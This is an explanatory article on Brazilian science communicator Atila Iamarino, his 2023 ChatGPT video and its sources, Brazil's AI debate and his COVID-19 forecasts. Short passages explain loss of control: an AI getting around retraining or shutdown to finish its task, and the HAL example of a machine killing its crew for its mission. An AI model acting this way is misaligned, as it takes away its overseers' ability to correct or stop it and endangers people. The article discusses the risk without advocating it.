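# Atila Iamarino's influence on Brazil's public conversation about AI, and criticisms of it

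## Who Atila Iamarino is and how he explains AI

Atila Iamarino is a Brazilian biologist and science communicator (*divulgador científico*). Most Brazilians who know his name learned it in 2020 from his warnings about COVID-19. He began covering artificial intelligence in early 2023 with a video on ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released in November 2022.

Iamarino's own research was on the evolution and spread of viruses, including HIV, Zika and Ebola. His CV on the research wiki OpenWetWare, *User:Atila Iamarino*, lists a biology degree (2002–2006) and a doctorate in microbiology (2006–2012) from the University of São Paulo, then postdoctoral posts there and, for a year from October 2013, in biostatistics at Yale. The state research agency FAPESP gives the same outline in its profile, *Atila Iamarino*. He and a fellow scientist, Carlos Hotta, started the blog network Lablogatórios in August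 2008, according to *Atila Iamarino*, his finalist profile for the Shorty Awards, a social-media prize. The network became ScienceBlogs Brasil, where he wrote the blog *Rainha Vermelha* ("Red Queen"). From 2013 he presented Nerdologia, a YouTube channel about the science behind comics, films and games. During the pandemic he built up his own channels with emergency money from the Instituto Serrapilheira, a private Brazilian funder of science, which later paid for videos on other subjects and helped set up the Instituto Não Ficção, a production company that supports his work. Serrapilheira's undated profile of him also lists him as a columnist at the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo*.

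Iamarino described his way of working long before he made anything about ChatGPT, in a June 2016 interview published in Soares (2017), *Atila Iamarino*. He said that a Nerdologia episode ran to about five minutes and covered five, six or even ten concepts, drawing on two or three books and three articles. He wanted to show where science enters something the viewer already likes, so that the viewer would go and read more elsewhere, and did not try to explain a subject completely. He assumed viewers had a secondary-school education, since five minutes left no room to explain what DNA is. He also hid the science on purpose. He put dark matter into an episode about teleportation powers because far fewer people would click on a video about dark matter. People looking for dark matter failed to find the episode as a result, and he accepted that.

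Iamarino made two other remarks in the interview that are relevant to the AI video. He said that about 90% of the information he took in came as audiobooks or podcasts, mostly in English, and that he found it hard to include Brazilian material. For an episode on racism, he had plenty of American studies but lacked Brazilian data. He did interview researchers at his own university for some episodes, including an ecologist on water shortages and an astronomer on planets outside the solar system.

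Iamarino had also already written about computers and the internet. A post on digital fluency from around the start of 2016, in the *Rainha Vermelha* archive at Unicamp (the University of Campinas), opens with the complaint that the internet makes each new generation shallower and less attentive. He identifies this as the whole argument of Nicholas Carr's book *The Shallows*.

### Language models and loss of control

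A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In the first stage the program receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might follow (strictly, to every token, which can be a piece of a word). A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that really followed gets a higher probability the next time. After billions of such adjustments the model can put a probability on a whole passage by multiplying the steps together:

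P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. To write, the program picks a next word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In the second stage, people write sample answers and rate the model's attempts, and developers train the model towards the answers people preferred.

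This is why, as OpenAI explains in a Portuguese-language e-book on adolescents and AI, ChatGPT does not retrieve finished answers from a database and can give different replies to the same question. The model and the chatbot are separate. In *ChatGPT, MariTalk e outros agentes de conversação*, a chapter of a Brazilian textbook on language processing, Paes and Freitas treat ChatGPT and the Brazilian MariTalk as applications that developers build on generative language models.

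Loss of control is the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and that nobody can correct or stop it. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice has gone wrong, but this isn't loss of control, because its makers can retrain it or switch it off. The worry is that a sufficiently capable system could get around such measures, for instance because a shutdown would keep it from finishing a task. Much of the international argument about AI risk is about how likely this is, so it matters whether a popular explainer mentions it.

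### The ChatGPT video

Iamarino (2023) wrote and presented *Este vídeo não foi feito pelo ChatGPT* ("ChatGPT did not make this video"), his account of the chatbot. Copies of the video's description were circulating by 27 March 2023. The description and its fifteen references outline his account but do not reproduce its wording. The description opens with links to channel membership and to Alura, an online technology school, and a joke that an AI did make the thumbnail.

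His team introduced chatbots as machines that developers train to converse much as a person would, and suggested that they could mark a turning point in how people use the internet and computers. The team told viewers they would learn how the technology works, what it could contribute, and which economic and social risks it brings. Pesquisa FAPESP (2023), the research agency's magazine, opened with a more modest claim. Its March cover story presented ChatGPT as a more advanced version of an existing model, GPT-3, with a friendly interface. According to the magazine, the chatbot's techniques were not particularly innovative, but access had changed. Only a small group had tested GPT-3, whereas anyone could use ChatGPT for free, and this amplified the impression of a disruptive technology. The two accounts are compatible, since an old technique can change habits once millions of people can use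 it.

On how the technology works, Iamarino listed a 2020 paper by Daniel Adiwardana and colleagues at Google, along with Google's blog post about it. They had built a chatbot, Meena, by training a model to predict the next turn in public social-media conversations. Human judges then rated whether each reply made sense in context and whether it was specific to that context, since a reply like "I don't know" makes sense almost anywhere. Versions of the model that were better at prediction also got higher ratings for conversation. Training a model to guess the next word yields something like conversation, which is perhaps the most surprising fact about chatbots for a layperson. Meena showed this almost three years before ChatGPT.

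The list ends with "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web", an essay that the American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang published in *The New Yorker* in February 2023. JPEG is a file format that makes photographs smaller by discarding fine detail, which programs replace with a smooth approximation when they open the file. Chiang began with an incident from 2013, when staff at a German construction company photocopied a house plan with three rooms of different sizes and the copy gave all three the same floor area. To save memory, the machine stored only one version of patches that looked alike, and its software had matched the three labels. Because the copy was sharp, nobody could tell by looking that it was wrong.

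Chiang argued that ChatGPT relates to the text of the web as that copy relates to the plan. Training compresses an enormous amount of text into a model that cannot store it word for word. The model therefore produces an approximation, and its good grammar hides the inaccuracies. On this view, an invented fact or reference is a compression error. Chiang added that paraphrasing makes ChatGPT look more capable than it is, because we tend to think a student who puts the textbook in new words has understood it rather than just memorised it.

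Much of this is right, and some of it is more literally true than the metaphor suggests, because prediction and compression are mathematically the same problem. If a model gives the next word a probability p, a coding scheme can store that word in about −log₂ p bits, so a word rated at one in two takes one bit and a word rated at one in 1,024 takes ten. Better predictions therefore produce smaller files. Later in 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind found that a language model used this way, though trained mostly on text, compressed images and recorded speech more tightly than the standard PNG and FLAC formats. Chiang's practical warning also still applies, since language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones. The blur is uneven, though, because they can reproduce some passages exactly, especially ones that occur many times in the training text.

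Other parts of the essay are now out of date. Chiang's main evidence that the model lacked understanding was that GPT-3 could add small numbers but failed on larger ones, as one would expect of a program that had absorbed many written sums without learning to carry the one. Later models do such sums easily, either by writing out the steps or by running a calculator program. Developers also now train models on many problems whose answers a computer can check, reinforcing the reasoning that reached the right result. This process has little to do with storing text. By late 2026 language models had proved theorems that no person had proved before, and even an exact copy of the web would not have contained those proofs.

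Chiang proposed judging a model's writing by whether it was good enough to train other models. Passing that test should give people confidence in the writing's quality, he wrote, but he suspected it would need a major breakthrough. Within months, researchers at Microsoft had trained phi-1, a small programming model, partly on textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Training models on synthetic text has since become common. So the JPEG comparison was a fair guide to the chatbot that Iamarino's viewers could open in March 2023, but someone who still relies on it will underrate the systems of 2026. A reference list can't show how far Iamarino endorsed the comparison in the video.

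### What he expected from it, and what worried him

The references on uses of AI cover medicine and writing. One is a 2022 paper on BioGPT, a language model that Renqian Luo and colleagues trained on the abstracts of biomedical articles. They evaluated it on tests including PubMedQA, a set of research questions that can be answered yes, no or maybe from an article's abstract. PubMedQA also has its own entry in the list. BioGPT is a natural example for a biologist because it shows a model sorting through a literature too large for anyone to read, though answering from a given abstract is much easier than advising a patient.

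Another is Dramatron, a DeepMind tool for writing plays and film scripts. Language models of that period couldn't keep a long text coherent, so Piotr Mirowski and colleagues designed Dramatron to work in layers. The writer supplies a one-sentence summary, and the program generates a title and characters, then a plot, then places, and finally dialogue. The writer can edit each layer before the next one begins. Fifteen theatre and film professionals tried it, and the researchers presented it as a co-writing tool. Iamarino also linked to type.ai, a commercial writing assistant. These examples all keep a person in charge of the result, which fits the small joke in the video's title.

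The description mentions economic and social risks without naming them, so the references are the best guide to which ones he had in mind. Most of the economic references concern Google. He listed the company's press release of June 2000 announcing the world's largest search engine, figures for its advertising revenue, and an article of December 2022 from the Brazilian site Tecnoblog on Google's realisation that ChatGPT put its business model at risk. He also listed a Reuters report on the record growth of ChatGPT's user base and a *Forbes* survey of rival chatbots. These sources support the argument that Google earns its money by placing advertisements among links, and that a person who gets a direct answer from a chatbot has less reason to look at the links. Websites that depend on visits from search would lose too.

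That forecast was half right. Google began putting AI-written answers above its search results, which is the change in habits that the video's description anticipated. But the company's advertising revenue still rose, from about $224 billion in 2022 to about $265 billion in 2024. The Google items in the list concern the company's revenue, and would not have prepared a viewer for Google to adopt the technology and keep its advertisers.

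The social risk that the references document best is a flood of machine-written text. They include a Reuters report of 21 February 2023 on a boom in Amazon e-books made with ChatGPT, and "A Concerning Trend", a post from the same month by Neil Clarke, editor of the American science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*. Clarke described a steep rise in submissions generated with chatbots, and a few days later he temporarily closed the magazine to new stories. Producing a plausible manuscript with a chatbot takes almost no effort, but an editor needs as long as ever to read it. The same imbalance threatens anyone who has to sort through submissions, from teachers to scientific journals. Unlike the Google forecast, this problem was already happening when the video came out.

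None of the fifteen references is about loss of control. In every case on the list, the software does what its user asks, and the harm comes from how people use it or from its effect on somebody's income. The latest date in the list is 23 February 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March, and the open letter in which researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems drew worldwide coverage only at the end of that month. A popular video about ChatGPT from the weeks covered by the list would probably have left the subject out, whoever made it, so its absence does not show that Iamarino considered loss of control and dismissed it.

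The list also matches what he had told Soares about his reading. Fourteen of the fifteen items are in English, and Tecnoblog is the only Brazilian source. None of the items is about Brazilian jobs, schools or law, or about how well chatbots handled Portuguese.

It is unknown whether his view of the risks has changed since then, because no later statement of his on AI has surfaced with both a date and a text to compare with the video. He may still have discussed the subject, since he has had a newspaper column and his own channels. Nerdologia episodes on AI are poor evidence of his view because they are not necessarily his work. Audible lists Filipe Figueiredo as the Nerdologia podcast's presenter and scriptwriter.

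## How much of Brazil's AI conversation he reaches, and who else is heard

Most of Iamarino's YouTube audience came for his pandemic coverage, before ChatGPT existed. YouTube counted 1,300,833 new subscribers to his own channel in 2020, when he was streaming about COVID-19. The latest dated total, from 2024, appears in Costa and Cruz's *"Trabalho de plataforma" e divulgadores de ciência*, which mentions an anonymous biologist, YouTuber and television presenter with more than 1.64 million subscribers. The description fits Iamarino. If it is him, his channel had gained only about 340,000 subscribers in all its other years, including those when he made his first videos on AI.

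Iamarino had 1 million Instagram followers in early 2025, according to Schmidt (2025), in *Credibilidade na balança*. That figure can't be added to his YouTube subscriber count, because many people presumably follow him on both. Schmidt gives 1.1 million followers across YouTube, Instagram and TikTok for Nunca Vi 1 Cientista, a project by two women scientists. Iamarino is therefore one of the bigger names in Brazilian science communication, but his YouTube subscribers equal less than 1% of Brazil's population of more than 200 million.

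None of these numbers is specific to AI. The circulating copies of the ChatGPT video's description don't include a view count, and no dated count has surfaced for any of his later AI videos. That leaves only subscriber counts, which are a poor guide to how many people watch his videos on AI.

### Subscribers, views and minutes

In Google's *Check your YouTube subscriber count*, the count is the number of viewers who have subscribed to follow a channel. It records a decision that someone made once. A person who subscribed in March 2020 for news of the virus still counts in 2024, even if she has never opened a video about AI. A view records one playing of one video, and the viewer may be a subscriber, a stranger whom YouTube sent there, or the same person for the third time. Time watched measures how much of the explanation people stayed for:

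viewer-minutes = views × length in minutes × average share watched

In a hypothetical comparison, a 15-minute video gets 500,000 views and people watch 40% of it on average, which yields 3 million viewer-minutes (500,000 × 15 × 0.4), or six minutes a view. A 30-second clip that 5 million people watch to the end yields only 2.5 million, despite having ten times the views. Half a minute is too short to learn how a language model works, but the clip does better if the aim is only to make the word "ChatGPT" familiar.

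The platform also affects who sees a video. Costa and Cruz cite a palaeontologist with over a million subscribers who wrote that the way YouTube works affects the choice of titles and keywords, and who the video reaches. With the wrong title, a good explanation of AI can fail to reach most of the people who would have liked it.

### AI on Brazilian YouTube in 2023

The best overview of the wider conversation is *O debate sobre Inteligência Artificial no YouTube* (Ituassu, Santos Junior and colleagues, 2023), a study from PUC-Rio, the Catholic university in Rio de Janeiro. The researchers collected 13,506 videos with "inteligência artificial" in the title and kept the 1,297 that were in Portuguese and had more than a thousand views. They used a program to record which videos YouTube suggested watching next, and sorted the videos into communities based on these links. They also downloaded the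 captions to find out what people were talking about.

| Community | Videos | Views | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and society | 1,600 | 94 million | Discussion of social effects; comic clips |
| Tutorials | 1,400 | 75 million | How to use particular tools |
| AI and art | 163 | 26 million | Mostly music made with AI |

The art videos averaged about 160,000 views each, nearly three times as many as the others. One of the most-watched videos in the society group was a May 2023 episode of the podcast Inteligência Ltda., with 1.5 million views. Its guests included Sérgio Sacani, another well-known science communicator. Much of the rest of that group was comedy.

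Monthly views peaked in July 2023 at 10.9 million, which the researchers connect with the release of ChatGPT's Android app. YouTube Shorts, vertical videos of 15 to 60 seconds, did best. Among the leading channels, those that used Shorts had 10.4 million views and those that posted only ordinary videos had 6.3 million. The most-viewed channel was Vinicius da Ilha, followed by Tinocando TV, Sem Zika and Izadoart. Sem Zika's videos included football trophies and club badges drawn by AI. More views do not necessarily mean more viewing time, though. Even if each of the 10.4 million views lasted a full minute, the ordinary videos would have been watched for longer in total if their views averaged a minute and forty seconds.

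YouTube's recommendations favoured different channels, led by BBC News Brasil. The others included the business podcast Os Sócios, the technology channels Mundo Conectado and Diolinux, and personal finance channels.

The study's text does not mention Iamarino, but this is little evidence about his audience, because the title of his video, *Este vídeo não foi feito pelo ChatGPT*, lacks the phrase the researchers searched for. This limit on the search is awkward for the whole study. It identifies ChatGPT as the main trigger of the debate and found 2,800 mentions of it, against 79 of Google's Bard, yet a video that named only ChatGPT in its title could not enter the sample.

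He may still be on the map through videos outside the sample. The three communities contain about 3,160 videos, but the sample had only 1,297, and the most-viewed tutorial dates from November 2022, outside the collection period. Presumably the communities also include videos that YouTube recommended next to the sampled ones. This would explain the total of 195 million views, when seven months at the July peak would give only 76 million. The report also gives the collection period inconsistently, as January to July 2022 in the method section and as 2023 elsewhere. The year must be 2023, since ChatGPT did not exist in July 2022.

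### The warning of catastrophe

Ituassu and colleagues found that a recurring subject in the videos was the possibility that machines could surpass people and escape their control. Their examples are two BBC News Brasil videos, one on the three stages of AI "and why the third could be fatal" and one on why scientists fear a catastrophic future. The three stages are usually defined as AI that handles single tasks, AI that matches people across most tasks, and AI that exceeds them.

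The argument for worrying about the third stage is roughly that companies are trying to build such systems, and that these systems may reach their goals by means nobody wanted, because nobody can write down everything they want from a system. If a system is also more capable than its supervisors, the argument goes, they may be unable to correct it in time. The argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious, hate anyone or work like a brain. Most of the disagreement is about the last step, since a system can be very good at its task and still not resist correction.

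The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, a critic of the AI industry, gave a good illustration of the middle step. When *Folha de S.Paulo* asked him in July 2023 whether he accepted the warnings about AI's danger to the human species, he called the risks "tremendous" and gave the example of HAL, the computer in the film *2001*. HAL's mission was to reach a destination with its crew, but nobody had thought to tell it not to kill them. Nicolelis said that people who delegate a task cannot supply all the restrictions that evolution has given us. *Comentários a uma entrevista de Miguel Nicolelis* (Setzer, 2023) reproduces the whole interview.

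Like the BBC, Iamarino thought something large was happening, and his video treated ChatGPT as a possible turning point. But his references deal with Google's business and a flood of machine-written text. In mid-2023, someone who let YouTube choose their next AI video was more likely to hear about loss of control than someone who relied on his reading list. Others in Brazil still share his emphasis. In *Especialista aponta os maiores perigos da Inteligência Artificial*, Rangel (2026) reports that Professor Giancarlo Guizzardi names cyberattacks and falsified data as the main risks.

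### Nicolelis and the marketing argument

Nicolelis is an emeritus professor at Duke University and a pioneer of brain-machine interfaces. Like Iamarino, he was a public voice during the pandemic, when he coordinated the scientific committee of Brazil's north-eastern states. He has used neural networks to interpret brain activity since the 1990s, so he does not object to the technique.

Nicolelis argued in 2023 that a program running on binary logic cannot be intelligent, because intelligence is a product of natural selection and emerges as organisms interact with their surroundings and with one another. In his view, a computer can beat the world chess champion because chess has fixed rules, but it could not survive a match night at the stadium of Palmeiras, his football club. He also argued that employers can use AI to push down wages, by telling a worker to accept a tenth of his present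 pay or lose the job to an application. Nicolelis doubted that software could fully replace human work, but the threat can be effective as long as the worker believes it, and in that sense AI is a marketing tool whether or not it works.

By August 2026, Miguel Nicolelis had broadened his criticism. In Terra's interview *Miguel Nicolelis reflete sobre impacto real da IA* (2026), he argued that AI companies make no profit, so they survive by raising their valuations, which they do by telling investors they are creating a god. He called this the marketing of fear and said that AI makes no difference at all in an ordinary person's life. He also cited American research in which most companies that adopted AI found no financial gain. *Entre Utopias e Distopias* (Bernardo, 2025) makes a related argument from communication studies: executives use exaggerated talk of a future superintelligence as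 marketing.

Warnings about AI can serve as marketing, since a company that says its product could end the world is also advertising how powerful the product is. But the warnings may still be true, and not everyone who gives them has that motive. In 2023 Nicolelis counted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, among the marketers, though Hinton had left Google that May so that he could talk freely about the risks.

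The claim about ordinary people is the easiest to test, and by 2026 it was wrong. More than a billion people use AI. *A corrida do Brasil por poder computacional* (2026), an issue of the magazine of Brazil's internet steering committee (CGI.br), reports growing use among students. OpenAI and Anthropic each take in billions of dollars a year from customers, so the business now has a market. Nicolelis may still have a point about the companies' finances, since revenue is not profit.

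He also contradicted his claim that AI makes no difference when he said, in the same interview, that human work in journalism, illustration and audiovisual production is disappearing and that chronic use of AI harms attention and creativity. Perhaps he means that people would be no worse off if AI vanished, which is how Terra first puts his view. That is a judgement about whether the changes are good, and usage figures cannot refute it.

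His view of what the systems can do has held up less well. He agreed in 2023 that language models were statistical parrots, and in 2026 he said AI builds "a future without a future" because it is based on what has already happened. But in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, a result that no earlier text contained. Nicolelis could fairly reply that mathematics, like chess, has fixed rules, and that the model still couldn't follow a football crowd, but a system can change the world without that ability.

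Iamarino and Nicolelis agree that chatbots make their text from other people's work. Nicolelis called ChatGPT a great plagiarist that mixes the work of thousands of people, and Iamarino listed Ted Chiang's comparison with a blurry copy, which makes nearly the same point. They disagree about the consequences. Iamarino expected chatbots to change how people use the internet, and so far he has been closer to right than Nicolelis.

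### Setzer's reply

Valdemar Setzer, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo, answered the 2023 interview point by point. He agreed that "machine learning" is a misleading name and that Hinton exaggerates. Nicolelis had said that AI is not artificial because people make it, and Setzer replied that by this reasoning a tractor would be natural. He also gave the programs more credit than Nicolelis did, saying that they have "incorporated intelligence" from their programmers but lack creative intelligence. He considered chatbots a technical marvel that no computer scientist would have thought possible in 2013.

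He is, however, the more radical of the two about minds. He believes that people have a free will that no machine can share. He also believes that the brain does not produce thought, which he presents as his own hypothesis and which few neuroscientists would accept.

Nicolelis had also appealed to Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. He said intuition, creativity and the sense of beauty were also non-computable, and that Turing's solution was to consult an "oracle", meaning a human being. Setzer had studied Turing's life and did not recognise the remark, which doesn't match Turing's 1939 paper. The oracle there is an abstract device, and the only thing Turing says about its nature is that it cannot be a machine. The proof also doesn't show that people can do what programs can't, since nobody has a general method for deciding whether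 programs stop either.

Setzer argues that someone should check any computer result that affects people before anyone acts on it. He adds that doctors who rely on diagnostic software may lose the ability to make a diagnosis themselves, and their checks would then be of little use. The tools on Iamarino's list also leave a person in charge, though the editors in his references are short of time rather than out of practice.

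### Roque on solving and inventing problems

In *'Hype da IA' não pode rebaixar o pensamento humano*, Tatiana Roque (2026) concedes more to AI than Nicolelis does. She is a mathematician and historian of science at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, and a city councillor. *Folha* published the essay in April, adapted from the introduction to her book *A Máquina e Nós* ("The Machine and Us").

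Roque opens with a mechanical flute player that drew crowds in Paris in 1738, and asks how far machines can imitate people. Her main argument starts from Turing's 1950 paper, which replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person. Turing predicted that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object. Roque reads this as a forecast that people would stop asking what thinking is. She calls the result "Turing's demon", by which she means that we start to measure our own intelligence by what machines can do. Her example is the self-driving truck, which is now considered a feat of artificial intelligence, although until recently nobody thought driving required intelligence.

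Drawing on her own field, mathematics, Roque counters that AI is excellent at solving problems, but good mathematicians also invent them. She proposes inventing problems as a test for machines. The Erdős result doesn't pass this test, since the model answered a question that a person had posed. But Roque overstates the contrast when she writes that professional mathematicians do nothing like solving set problems. They spend much of their time proving things, and a long proof requires them to invent smaller problems along the way.

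Her history of the field is less reassuring than she intends. She takes the collapses in enthusiasm for AI in the 1970s and 1980s as a reminder that the present course is not inevitable, but they followed promises that researchers had failed to keep. When she wrote, the AI success she had to explain was at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The following month, an AI model settled Erdős's question, which had been open for eighty years.

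Roque's political argument doesn't depend on any of this. She writes that hype distracts people from what AI does to jobs and natural resources, and weakens the will to steer it. She cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who finds the productivity gains modest so far and wants societies to direct technical change. Iamarino shares her interest in economic effects and, drawing on Chiang, her suspicion that people too easily mistake fluent output for understanding. His references are about what chatbots will do to Google, editors and readers, whereas Roque asks who should decide what the technology is for. Her argument has also reached readers beyond *Folha*. In October, *Você jamais saberá o que ainda podemos ser* (Sponchiato, 2026) presented the book to readers of the news magazine *Veja*.

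### Influence beyond the audience

When YouTube interviewed Iamarino about his growth in 2020, he said he was most excited about how to use his new audience to bring people more science and education. View counts can't show whether he has done this for AI, because they don't measure his effect on viewers.

Iamarino's influence might show in the debate on Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies. He might have been invited to a hearing or cited in a report, or an amendment might follow his argument. Summaries by the Chamber's consultants could contain such evidence. For example, *Informação Técnica*, by Carneiro, Fernandes and Diniz, summarises a seminar on the bill held in Curitiba on 22 October 2025. It is unclear whether Iamarino appears anywhere in the bill's record. He has had access to politicians, since Serrapilheira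 credits him with giving scientific advice to deputies, senators and ministers. But the foundation mentions this in an account of his COVID-19 work and does not connect it with AI.

He may also reach people through schools, since he has long made videos for people with a secondary education. The evidence would be lesson plans, textbooks or teachers' own accounts that use his material on AI, but how many exist is also unclear.

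His effect on public opinion is the hardest to measure. People who choose a science channel probably already knew more about chatbots than other Brazilians, so a survey finding that his viewers know more wouldn't show that they learned it from him. A fairer test would randomly assign volunteers to watch his ChatGPT video or one on another subject, then ask both groups the same questions about AI that day and a month later. The difference between the groups' answers would measure the video's effect, and the second round would show how much of it lasted.

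## What his COVID-19 warnings did, and whether the method suits AI

On 20 March 2020, when Brazil had 793 confirmed cases of COVID-19 and eleven deaths, Iamarino spoke live on YouTube for an hour and a quarter about what the country needed to do in the next few days. He told viewers that a million or more Brazilians could die within months. *One Biologist, One Million Deaths* (d'Andréa and Costa, 2023) found that the video had more than 4.6 million views in under a week. A copy on a Facebook fan page drew another 1.1 million. Brazilians came to call the broadcast the "one million deaths live".

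*Atila, o lançador de alertas* (Alcântara, Souza and colleagues, 2021) quotes the recording at length. Iamarino began by advising anxious people to skip it. He had switched off the chat because this was straight talk "with real numbers", and had put a link to his CV under the video. He expected no vaccine or effective treatment in the coming months, so the only defence was to avoid catching the virus. It could infect the whole population because nobody had caught it before. He expected hospitals to collapse in April. He said testing would not give enough warning because patients would already be in hospital by the time a positive result came back.

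The death figures came from a model that Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London had published four days earlier. It simulates individual people who meet at home, school, work and elsewhere, and who infect one another with set probabilities. The researchers ran it for Britain and the United States under different policies. The model included no Brazilian data, so Iamarino scaled the results himself, and ten days later he called this a rough extrapolation. The model projected 2.2 million American deaths with no measures, and adjusting for Brazil's smaller population gives about 1.4 million.

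That was his figure for deaths by August 2020 if Brazil did nothing. If the country only mitigated the spread, by closing some places and restricting some movement, he expected a million deaths or more. If it suppressed the spread by stopping nearly all movement, as China had, he expected a few thousand. These are conditional projections, estimates of what will happen if stated conditions hold.

The well-known figure of one million therefore applied to half measures. Even friendly accounts got this wrong. Valery (2020), reporting for the news site Rede Brasil Atual, linked the figure to doing nothing, and d'Andréa and Costa do the same in their introduction, although they describe the three cases correctly later.

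### Why a few hundred cases could justify stopping a country

Five days before the livestream, Iamarino had posted a 17-minute video in which he drew a graph by hand to show how cases multiply if people don't isolate. In exponential growth a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. If it doubles every T days, then after t days it has grown from N₀ to

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

If 100 cases double every three days, they become 102,400 after 30 days, or ten doublings. Halfway through the month there are only 3,200, and half of the final total appears in the last three days. A week's delay multiplies the number of cases by about five. This is what Iamarino meant when he said that acting a week or two later would eventually cause tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths.

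The formula holds only for a while. After 63 days it would give 210 million cases, roughly the population of Brazil. Growth slows long before then because infected people increasingly meet others who have already had the virus.

### Did the forecast fail?

Critics attacked the forecast almost at once. The commentator Bernardo Küster called Iamarino irresponsible in a video with more than half a million views. The attacks peaked in July, when his name trended on Twitter as users urged others to "cancel" him. The forecast was for deaths by August, and by the first of that month Brazil had recorded 93,563. One user made the more technical complaint that he relied on a single study and presented models without knowing how to build one.

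Iamarino replied on 28 August with a broadcast called "Where is the one million?". He distinguished predictions from the scenarios that epidemiologists describe, and pointed out that the March model had no scenario for a country between the extremes. He also admitted that he had been "very innocent" to give a number. He had learned that official statements avoid fixed estimates because people will hold you to them.

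He is right about the 1.4 million. States and cities closed schools and businesses, so the condition was never met and the death toll does not disprove the figure. He was also right that the virus was dangerous. Brazil's recorded death toll had passed 680,000 by the end of 2022 and passed 700,000 in March 2023.

His figure of a million deaths is harder to defend. Brazil had some closures and movement restrictions but never a national lockdown, which is close to what he had described as mitigation. By the end of August 2020 it had recorded about 120,000 deaths, roughly an eighth of his figure. His estimate for suppression was much too low. A week after the livestream, Imperial's modellers estimated that Brazil itself would have about 1.15 million deaths if it did nothing and about 44,000 even with early suppression. Iamarino presented the new estimates to his viewers on 28 March.

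On 30 March he said on *Roda Viva*, TV Cultura's long-running interview programme, that the figures might be off by an order of magnitude, and that it was the speed that had frightened him, with everything happening between March and August. An error of that size would account for the gap, but he had promised real numbers in the livestream. He was most wrong about the speed. The deaths came over three years, during which new variants spread and most Brazilians were vaccinated, so the final toll doesn't vindicate a forecast for August 2020 either.

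He had already given another defence in his *Folha* column in May, arguing that shocking projections lead to quarantine, quarantine holds down the cases, and people then ask where the cases are. He compared this with the millennium bug, which seemed trivial afterwards because the world had spent billions fixing it. He called it the prevention paradox, after the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, although Rose's paradox was that a measure can help a population greatly while offering little to each person in it.

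The argument is sound, but it can be used to excuse any warning that doesn't come true, so it needs evidence that the precautions made the difference. Brazil's later death toll provides some. Deaths reached about 3,000 a day in April 2021, three times the plateau of mid-2020, so the virus could have done much more harm in the first months than it did. The evidence that Iamarino's warning led to the precautions is weaker. Alcântara and colleagues note that most states and cities tightened their rules after the livestream. But São Paulo and the Federal District had begun distancing measures the week before, and the health minister had warned that the health system would collapse a few hours before Iamarino went live. He probably persuaded many people to stay at home, and he was one of several people urging governments to take precautions.

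### Where his authority came from

d'Andréa and Costa wanted to know how a YouTuber became, for some months, the main spokesman for science in Brazil. They followed his YouTube channel and Twitter account from March to August 2020 and examined five videos closely, one of them the *Roda Viva* interview. They added press articles, interviews and followers' posts, and traced where people had shared the livestream on Facebook.

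D'Andréa and Costa take from the sociologist Gil Eyal the idea that expertise is a network of people, tools and institutions, and that nobody has it alone. Iamarino's doctorate was one part of this network, and he said in the livestream that he was using his "licence" as a scientist. But many Brazilians have doctorates in microbiology, and d'Andréa and Costa attribute his rise also to his years of practice with online platforms and an audience that felt it knew him. The federal government also left a gap by failing to coordinate a response. Institutions then added to his standing. He joined an electoral court project against disinformation, and in June 2021 he was the only Latin American among five communicators in the opening session of a World Health Organization conference.

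He also changed his approach to politics. On *Roda Viva* he avoided judging President Jair Bolsonaro, and some viewers called him an *isentão*, a fence-sitter. A year later he told BBC Brasil that the country had bet on a "genocidal" strategy.

This is a close reading of one case, without a survey of viewers, so it explains how he gained standing but can't show how many people followed his advice. *A Divulgação Científica em Tempos de Pandemia* (Corte and Tellaroli, 2021) matches nine of his videos from January to March 2020 with subscriber counts from the tracking site Social Blade. The channel had 176,000 subscribers around the time of his first coronavirus video, on 31 January, and 873,000 at the end of March. It gained 350,000 in the week of the livestream alone. But it had already gained 70,000 the week before, as the outbreak took over the news, so the livestream can't account for all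 of the growth.

Corte and Tellaroli also describe how he structured the broadcasts, giving first the current situation, then data from countries the virus had reached earlier, and finally the steps to take. With AI, he has the audience and the practice but not the research background, and it is much less clear what comparable data he would present or what steps he would recommend.

### Epidemic growth and AI growth

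Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compared AI with the COVID-19 pandemic in a September 2025 blog post. He thought commentators who dismissed AI because of its current mistakes were repeating the error of early 2020, when anyone could have extrapolated the rise in cases. No such comparison by Iamarino has surfaced, and the contrasts that follow are not his or Schrittwieser's.

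Schrittwieser relied partly on a chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, however long the model takes. METR pays experts to do tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

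p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals H, the chance is one half.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, and every 130.8 days since 2023. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with results from a new set of tests. These included much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

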